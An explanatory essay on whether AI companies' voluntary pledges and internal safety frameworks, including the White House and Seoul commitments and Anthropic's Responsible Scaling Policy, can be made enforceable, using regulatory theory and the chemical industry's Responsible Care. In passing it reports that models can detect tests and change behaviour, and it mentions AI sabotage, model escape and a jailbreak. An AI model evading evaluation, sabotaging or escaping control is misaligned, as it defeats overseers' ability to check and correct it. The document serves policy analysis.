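# Whether AI companies' voluntary codes and internal safety rules can be made effective under public regulation

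## Why regulators rely on AI developers, and how to judge whether it works

Laws and policy papers use the term "frontier developers" for the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 these companies have made public promises about safety and written internal rules for testing models and responding if one proves dangerous. For most of that time, no statute covered these matters. Legislators in the European Union, California and elsewhere have since passed laws that build on these promises and rules. The laws require a developer to have safety rules and follow them, but let it decide much of what the rules contain. The disagreement over whether this can work is mostly about who should write the rules and who should be able to punish a company for breaking them.

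The companies' promises take several forms. A *pledge* is a voluntary promise to a government or the public, with no legal penalty for breaking it. In 2023, for instance, several developers promised the Biden administration that they would publish reports on what their models could do. A *code* is a written set of commitments that several companies can sign, with or without legal effect. The G7 governments issued a code without legal effect in 2023. It covers, among other things, the security of model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, the G7's work on AI since then has produced principles and codes of conduct but no enforceable regulation.

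A *safety framework* is a developer's own document on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. In early 2025, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### The case for relying on developers

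A developer has the model, including unreleased versions, along with the test results and the people who ran the tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that frontier labs hold the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for the study in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter AI safety bill. The report's own evidence that the danger of weapons and cyber misuse had grown came largely from documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described tests of their own models.

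Governments have little capacity to assess AI models themselves. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the budget of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, at $15 million, too little to assess models reliably and systematically. The same paper reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. The government had not established that Fable posed more risk than other models. It relied instead on another company, which had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's guardrails, and had alerted officials who took no part in the earlier safety evaluations. An essay in Just Security argues that a government still needs the strongest labs even if it declines to regulate them.

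Specialists are also scarce. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to carrying out California's frontier AI law, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. By the time it appeared, one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had moved to Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, had moved to OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, had gone to the California agency that receives developers' incident reports. Specialists therefore move to government as well as to companies, but a state that wants people who understand frontier models is hiring from the same small pool as the companies.

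Regulators also rely on developers because AI changes quickly. Frontier AI "moves on a different clock" from federal rulemaking, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) puts it. The bill that Newsom vetoed would have picked out models partly by the computing power used to train them. Within months, as Bommasani and colleagues describe, developers were getting large gains from computing power used while a model is answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a given level of performance needed less computing power than before. Legislatures therefore face what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

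Developers have also had three years of practice and have learned some things that are hard to learn any other way. In May 2025, Anthropic added its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although it had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring them. Someone drafting a law from scratch might well have required safeguards only after tests proved a model dangerous, and that rule would not have required them for Claude Opus 4.

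### What does not follow

Regulators need developers' information, and they would be foolish to write technical rules without developers' experience. But this is not a reason to let developers decide how much risk the public must bear, because that decision concerns other people's interests and knowing the model well does not settle it. Nor is it a reason to let developers judge whether they have kept their own rules.

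There is some historical reason to resist both steps. Bommasani and colleagues look at two industries that knew more about their products than anyone else. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in private research and funded campaigns to cast doubt on them. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. In both cases, the companies with the best information were unreliable sources of it. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have published unwelcome results about their own models. But the argument applies to any company that profits from one answer and controls the evidence for it, whatever its motives.

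The California study also found developers alone "simply inadequate" to understand the technology's risks and harms, many of which appear only after release. Outside testers number in the thousands, come from more varied backgrounds than company staff, and are not paid by the developer. Yet companies' terms of service have often forbidden their research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection to do it. A law could open the models to outside researchers, and the $15 million is a budget decision, so part of the regulators' dependence on developers is a choice made by companies and legislatures.

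The California study uses "trust but verify" to describe a division of labour in which developers contribute expertise and make claims, and someone independent checks those claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues read California's law the same way, with companies designing their risk practices and disclosing the evidence for them, and government bodies verifying it. They also concede that the state still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

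Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, has responded to this argument in a series of articles for the Brookings Institution. His *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (September 2026) focuses on how to ensure that labs make decisions in the public interest. Wheeler does not dispute that developers know the most, and in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), he and Blair Levin urged policymakers to encourage those who know the most to set standards. But they argued that a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest participant and has no enforcement. They wanted a supervised process that includes civil society, followed by audits and penalties. When AI executives offered the G7 a shared standards scheme in 2026, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended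 accepting it on much the same conditions.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outsiders to test frontier models before release. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) opposes a regulator under White House control but holds that companies with internal safety systems still lack independent standard-setting and auditing. Hardly anyone now argues that a developer should be the only judge of itself. The harder problem is separating expertise from authority, which is less simple than the argument above suggests. Whoever designs the test for a "dangerous" model largely decides what counts as dangerous, and a regulator who cannot tell a weak test from a strong one will approve whatever it is given.

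### Four kinds of legal backing

The law can back a company's own rules to very different degrees. At one end it does *nothing specific*, as with a pledge. General law still applies, but only after the fact. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the 1988 Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet. Prosecutors convicted its author under a general computer crime statute, but the security flaws the worm had exposed remained.

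A legislature can instead impose *a duty to publish and follow*, as California did in 2025. The developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, and breaking the framework becomes a breach of the law. The duty can also help protect employees who report violations. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts, and before the change, as the California study noted, releasing a model in breach of the company's safety policy might not have been illegal. The duty does not set the framework's content, so a company that commits to little in its framework has few obligations.

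*A code that gives a presumption of conformity* is an officially recognised text that spells out how to meet a broad duty set by statute. Authorities presume that a company following the code complies with the law unless someone shows otherwise. A company may use its own method instead, but must prove that it is good enough. The presumption encourages companies to follow the code, and the need for official recognition gives authorities some say over the text. The EU code for AI models is slightly weaker because signatories may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but only formal European standards give the full presumption.

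The remaining arrangement is *an industry body under public supervision*. The usual model is FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. According to the Cato Institute (2026), FINRA and its predecessors relied on industry participants to write rules, inspect firms and discipline or expel members, while the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised these bodies, reviewed their rules and kept authority over the most important decisions. Lawfare reports that Google proposed a similar body for AI in June 2026. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, allows such bodies only a narrow role. An obvious worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates.

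### Enforced self-regulation and management-based regulation

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, addressed this problem in a 1982 *Michigan Law Review* article that proposed *enforced self-regulation*. Under his proposal, each company writes rules fitted to its own business and submits them to a public agency. Interest groups comment, and the agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. Approved rules have the force of law. The company pays for its own inspectors, who must be independent of the managers they inspect, and government staff mainly check that the inspectors are independent and tough. If management overrules the inspectors, the head of compliance must by law tell the agency. US coal mining works partly this way. An operator writes a roof control plan for its own mine, and once a federal agency approves the plan, the operator must follow it.

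Braithwaite expected companies to know their own hazards better than an agency could and to update their rules faster. He also expected some to write rules that made evasion easy, and he doubted that internal inspectors could ever be wholly independent. The scheme therefore needs companies large enough to support an inspectorate and an agency able to reject a bad draft. Frontier developers easily meet the first condition. Because they are so few, the burden of approving thousands of private rulebooks, which worried Braithwaite, mostly disappears. The weak point is the agency's competence. California's law avoids this problem by requiring no approval, so the state enforces rules that no public body has ratified.

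Ian Ayres and Braithwaite extended the idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and, if that fails, move through warnings and civil penalties to criminal charges and the loss of a licence. They expected companies to cooperate at the persuasion stage only if they believed the regulator could and would impose the harshest penalties. To keep companies from capturing the regulator, they wanted public interest groups to see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations and have the same power to sue. The Fable 5 directive looks odd by this standard because the US government used a severe sanction without first going through the milder ones.

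In a 2003 article in the *Law & Society Review*, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer asked at what stage government should intervene. It can prescribe equipment or methods, which works when firms are alike, or set limits on results, which works when inspectors can measure them. Where firms differ and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer recommended *management-based regulation*, which requires each firm to study its own hazards and plan for them. Food safety is the standard example, because a dairy and a cannery have different hazards and inspectors can't test every tin.

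Frontier AI fits that description well. Developers keep changing their methods, and nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened. But Coglianese and Lazer added that a duty to plan is enough only where the firm's interests roughly match the public's. Otherwise, government must also make the firm carry out its plan, and must be able to tell a serious plan from paperwork. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas 2026) gives reason to doubt that these interests match, because a developer that spends more on safety releases later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would have paid for its next model.

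### Five questions

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) describes voluntary commitments as the governance actually in place for the most capable AI systems, and judges them by the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability. The test requires that outsiders can observe what the company does, and that a competent body can demand reasons and impose consequences. Combined with the theories above, it gives five questions to ask about any rule a company writes for itself.

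1. **Is the promise specific enough to be broken?** A promise to "test responsibly" is compatible with almost any conduct. A promise to withhold a model until it passes a named test is not, though words such as "significantly" can let the vagueness back in.

2. **Can outsiders see whether it is kept?** In 2024 an index of major developers gave them an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Much of what a safety framework covers also happens before release, when the public has no access to the model.

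3. **Does anyone independent check?** It matters who pays the checkers, how much time and access they get, and whether they may publish what they find. Even good access has limits, since Rost points out that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour.

4. **Does a breach cost more than it gains?** What counts is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If regulators catch one breach in ten, a fine of $1 million deters only breaches worth less than $100,000, and an early release can be worth far more than that to a frontier developer.

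5. **Can the company change the promise alone?** Under a purely voluntary scheme it can, and it can also leave. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee in 2026 and, as Thomas notes, gave its competitors' pace as a reason. Under Braithwaite's scheme a company that wanted to do the same would have had to persuade the agency first.

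## The White House pledges of 2023 and the Seoul pledges of 2024

AI developers made their first major joint promises to a government in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The original text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In it, the companies promised to:

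1. Test models for dangerous abilities and other flaws, with staff and outside experts playing the attacker. Developers call this red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help users tell when sound or images came from AI, for instance through watermarks.
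6. Publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do, and which uses suit it.
7. Give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are much easier to break than others. The red-teaming promise lists the dangers that testers must look at, including help with biological weapons, control of physical systems and a model's capacity to copy itself. Under the seventh promise, companies "commit generally" to things like "protecting children", and it is hard to think of anything a large company might do that would clearly breach that.

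The promises about particular models also had a narrow scope at first, covering only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else then on the market. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best existing model. Without that change, a company some way behind the leaders could have signed and had almost nothing to do.

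The companies said they intended the pledges to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The administration called them a first step towards binding obligations. But the clause names nobody to decide when a regulation covers the same issues, and it is unclear whether a state law would count. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but took no action on the pledges, and the White House commitment of September 2026 is a separate document. The 2023 pledges may therefore still formally stand, although nobody is responsible for checking whether the companies keep them.

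### Scoring the White House pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on the eight promises. They divided the promises into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the pledge. A company received a 1 on an indicator if its own publications, up to December 31, 2024, met a written criterion, and a 0 otherwise. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole group settled the rest.

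The promise to protect model weights includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", which could mean anything from strict physical security to a written staff policy. Wang and colleagues gave a company a 1 if its publications indicated that it restricts access to the weights themselves to authorised staff who need it, and a 0 otherwise. Controls on code or training data did not count. OpenAI got a 1 because it had described an internal service, AccessManager, that governs access to sensitive resources including model weights. Anthropic got a 0 because its safety framework discussed tools for managing access but did not tie them to the weights.

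The result was reversed on another indicator for the same promise, a programme to detect insider threats. Anthropic's framework mentioned such a programme, and the researchers found no evidence of one at OpenAI. Both companies therefore scored two points out of three on weight security. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points of the total, so a slightly different sentence in one document would have closed the gap between OpenAI's overall score of 83 percent and Anthropic's 80.

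The larger differences in scores are more informative. In the published version, Wang and colleagues give a mean score of 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies averaged 17 percent on the security of model weights, and 11 of the 16 got zero. (The paper's detailed tables have 23 percent and ten zeros because Palantir gets full marks there by default, as a company that does not develop frontier models.) The averages were 34 percent for rewarding outside reporting and 35 percent for red-teaming.

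Companies averaged 92 percent on watermarking, but half of them made no audio or images and got their points automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would have done anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Self-interest does not fully explain which promises companies kept. A company that pays outsiders to find flaws has good reason to advertise the fact, yet eight of the 16 scored zero on bug bounties.

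### What a disclosure score can miss

All these figures measure what companies disclosed, though only the sixth of the eight promises, on public reporting, obliged them to publish anything. A company that guarded its weights very well but disclosed nothing, perhaps because the details would help a thief, would score zero. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the weight-security indicators, so some disclosure must be compatible with security. That seems right, but the 17 percent is still weak evidence that companies protect their weights badly. It is good evidence that an outsider could not tell how well they protect them.

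The method can also score companies too highly. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step, even where a company did something contradictory elsewhere, because the pledge included no way to weigh one against the other.

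The scores also do not establish that signing changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the September group averaged 45 percent. The first group had slightly longer to publish, but both had more than 15 months, and the researchers suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the pledge better. They recommend that future pledges set specific goals, state what evidence would show that those goals were met, and require companies to report what they did, including whether they would have done it without the pledge.

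### The Seoul pledge and its deadline

The next pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, did include something outsiders could check. Sixteen companies agreed on it with the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. Nine of them had also signed the White House pledges. The other seven were xAI and six companies outside the United States: Zhipu AI in China, Mistral AI in France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung in South Korea.

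In the Seoul commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". At least on paper, that promise is specific enough to be broken, but each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. It could also change its approach if it published its reasons. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous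 models, but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

The deadline was February 10, 2025. A month later, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, listed 12 published frameworks. Two came from Magic and Nvidia, which joined the pledge after Seoul. The other ten came from the original 16 companies, and nine of those were finished, while xAI's was still a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and found that most of the 16, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part of the promise.

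The deadline probably led more companies to adopt safety frameworks. METR's survey covered three frameworks in August 2024 and 12 the following March. The pledge cannot explain OpenAI's framework, which the company's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) dates to December 2023, before Seoul, or Anthropic's, which is older still.

In December 2025 METR still counted only 12 frameworks from the 20 signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. A missed deadline is among the easiest breaches to see, but the pledge set no penalty for it.

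### What the published frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a document is also an easy standard to meet. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them. One criterion is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept in each area, which for biological weapons might be a number of deaths. Scores run from 0, for no mention, to 100, and a framework scores lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will".

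The table sets their overall scores beside two elements that METR looked for, both close to the heart of the Seoul promise.

| Company | Capability thresholds (METR) | Conditions for halting deployment (METR) | Overall score (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% |
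| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | 8% |

Cohere was an original signatory in Seoul, and its framework has neither element. The Seoul text also allows other kinds of thresholds, such as estimates of risk, so a "No" in the first column is not automatically a breach.

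The median score was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues concede that low marks may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation, and Anthropic's 34 percent does not mean that it does a third of what it should. The companies' shortfall against existing industry practice is harder to dismiss. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing provisions would together score 75 percent and the median company scores 20.

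The most common gaps are fairly basic. No company had a real process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed, and all scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Plans for a model that escapes its developer's control mostly described research that had yet to be done. Many companies left themselves discretion, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even over decisions as large as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail the role of a senior executive responsible for risk.

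These grades cover only the wording of frameworks, so they don't reflect whether a company follows its document or has strong practices it hasn't written down. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, the one they ranked third. They graded Anthropic's framework as it stood before its 2026 revision.

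xAI's record illustrates the distance between a framework and conduct. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without them. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. METR still credits xAI with thresholds, but the framework describes them as ones the company "may utilize".

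### Responsible Care: a pledge with a comparison group

Neither group of researchers compared signatories with companies that had not signed, so neither could establish what signing achieved. Evidence on that question has to come from another industry. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association started in 1989. Public trust in chemical companies had collapsed after a series of accidents. The worst, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

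Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes called for continual reductions in waste, for example, but didn't specify how large they should be. Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent the association the results, signed by their chief executives. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It did not require outside verification of the results and had never expelled a member for falling short.

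King and Lenox had data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants above a certain size must report their emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. A chemical with a threshold of one pound counted 5,000 times as much as one with a threshold of 5,000 pounds.

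They then estimated, for each sector and year, how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant's relative performance was the difference between its actual and predicted emissions, and a firm's was the weighted average across its plants. Finally, they tested whether members improved faster from one year to the next than non-members, allowing for factors such as size, public visibility and how dirty the firm was at the start.

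Responsible Care's members did not improve faster than other firms, and in the simpler models they improved more slowly. Firms that polluted heavily for their sector had also been more likely to join. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant in models that controlled for fixed differences between firms, but those models can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, but much weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

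King and Lenox suspect opportunism, since a poor performer could join, look like everyone else and face less outside pressure. But the programme may also have pushed non-members to improve, by drawing attention to them or raising expectations of the whole industry. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and non-members' reductions sped up after 1990. A comparison of members with non-members would miss any such benefit.

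In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Looking back in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that successful programmes tend to have both impartial checks on compliance and pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

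### How far the chemical case carries over

The AI pledges share the features that King and Lenox blamed. Companies promised activities more than results, set their own targets and reported on themselves, and nobody could punish them. Their motive for joining is also similar. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives each firm a reason to join and a temptation to leave the work to others.

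The AI pledges differ from Responsible Care in ways that favour the AI developers. The Seoul pledge has 20 signatories, while Responsible Care had 160, and in a small group one or two members may care enough about the shared reputation to carry more than their share of the cost. The first companies to sign the White House pledges were also the most open about their practices, whereas Responsible Care attracted the dirtier firms. But a company can be open without being safe, and nobody has a measure of safety that would show whether the AI pledges attracted the safer companies or the less safe ones.

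That lack of a measure is the main obstacle to repeating the study. Emissions happen every day, and a plant can count them. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance, and the disasters that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent are also rare. There is also almost no comparison group, since most leading developers signed at least one of the pledges. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign in Seoul, differ from the signatories in many other ways.

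King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the government required plants to report their emissions whether or not their owners had joined the program. AI developers had no comparable duty when they made their promises in 2023 and 2024, so anyone checking whether they kept those promises has to start with what the companies chose to publish.

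## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its 2026 revision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework of its kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. Anthropic has kept every version of the policy public since September 2023, along with a log of changes and its own account of times it fell short. Outsiders can therefore trace the policy's best-known promise, to pause if safeguards fell behind the models, from when Anthropic made it to when Anthropic dropped it on February 24, 2026.

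### How the original policy worked

Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments. The company first named capabilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. For each of these thresholds, it set out the safeguards a model would need against misuse by customers and theft of the weights. It then tested its models at fixed intervals, at first every three months. The tests were meant to leave a margin, so that Anthropic would know when a model was approaching a threshold. If a model reached the threshold, the company could not go further with it until the stricter safeguards were in place.

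Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above, which were meant for the most dangerous models, largely undefined. It hoped to fill them in once it understood what such models could do.

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". But the 2023 text already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.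 As Williams and Freund point out, this made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle. The exception was in a footnote, however, and Anthropic did not correct the many people who thought the promise was binding.

The company hoped that making safeguards a requirement for launching a model would get its own teams to build them in time. It also hoped that competitors would copy the policy, in what it called a "race to the top", and that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers that the danger was real.

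### What Anthropic learned from running it

The first of these hopes largely came true. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It put the full standard into effect in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and some companies later added their own classifiers against biological weapons.

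Anthropic also broke some of its rules. In October 2024, Anthropic reported four shortfalls from the policy's first year:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced the tasks in a test of autonomy without first changing the policy, which arguably required it to.
- Some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step.
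- In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. But in three of the four cases, it responded partly by changing the rule. It doubled the interval between tests to six months, clarified the ambiguous wording, and replaced the fixed margin with a general requirement to estimate how models would improve. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 standard, it also dropped the standard's requirement to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. Each change may have been sensible, but none needed approval from anyone outside the company.

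The thresholds were a bigger problem. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The company added the safeguards as a precaution, but it could not easily persuade competitors or governments with evidence that it found unclear itself.

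Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to investigate too closely whether a model had crossed a threshold, and to conclude that it hadn't, because declaring that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The highest safety levels also looked unattainable for one company. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a US research organisation, which found that securing model weights against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

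### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises both for the four capabilities the policy covers.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
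| Helping expert-backed teams to make new weapons, with effects far worse than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against state hackers |
| Sabotage by AI systems that have access to sensitive assets | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour and on how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
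| Automating research, above all AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test models' behaviour, and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers top-tier states, the models themselves and insiders up to the chief executive |

The middle column mostly lists activities, while the right-hand column lists results. A company can log its development work and still have an unsafe model. Under its old policy, Anthropic had presented some of the results in the right-hand column as its own commitments.

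The policy adds two kinds of document. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals that are "ambitious but achievable" and that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress toward these goals and says it will try to avoid lowering one just because it cannot meet it. A *Risk Report*, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by its board and by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission.

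Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. "Highly capable" originally meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. The review is fairly demanding. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report, may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish their criticism as long as they do not reveal confidential information. A third party also checks roughly once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

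An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the pause promise. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it promises to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic also promises a significant effort, though not necessarily a delay, to match any better safeguard that a competitor has adopted at similar cost.

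These conditions don't cover the case in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay then, although that is when competition puts safety under the most pressure. Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Since companies seldom have good evidence about each other's safeguards, the starting point will often determine how strong Anthropic's safeguards are.

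### The argument about competition, in numbers

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An example with two companies, each deciding whether to pause or race, makes the structure of this argument clearer. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a company, with company A's result first.

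| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Company B pauses, Company A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both companies race and end up with 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by pausing together. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

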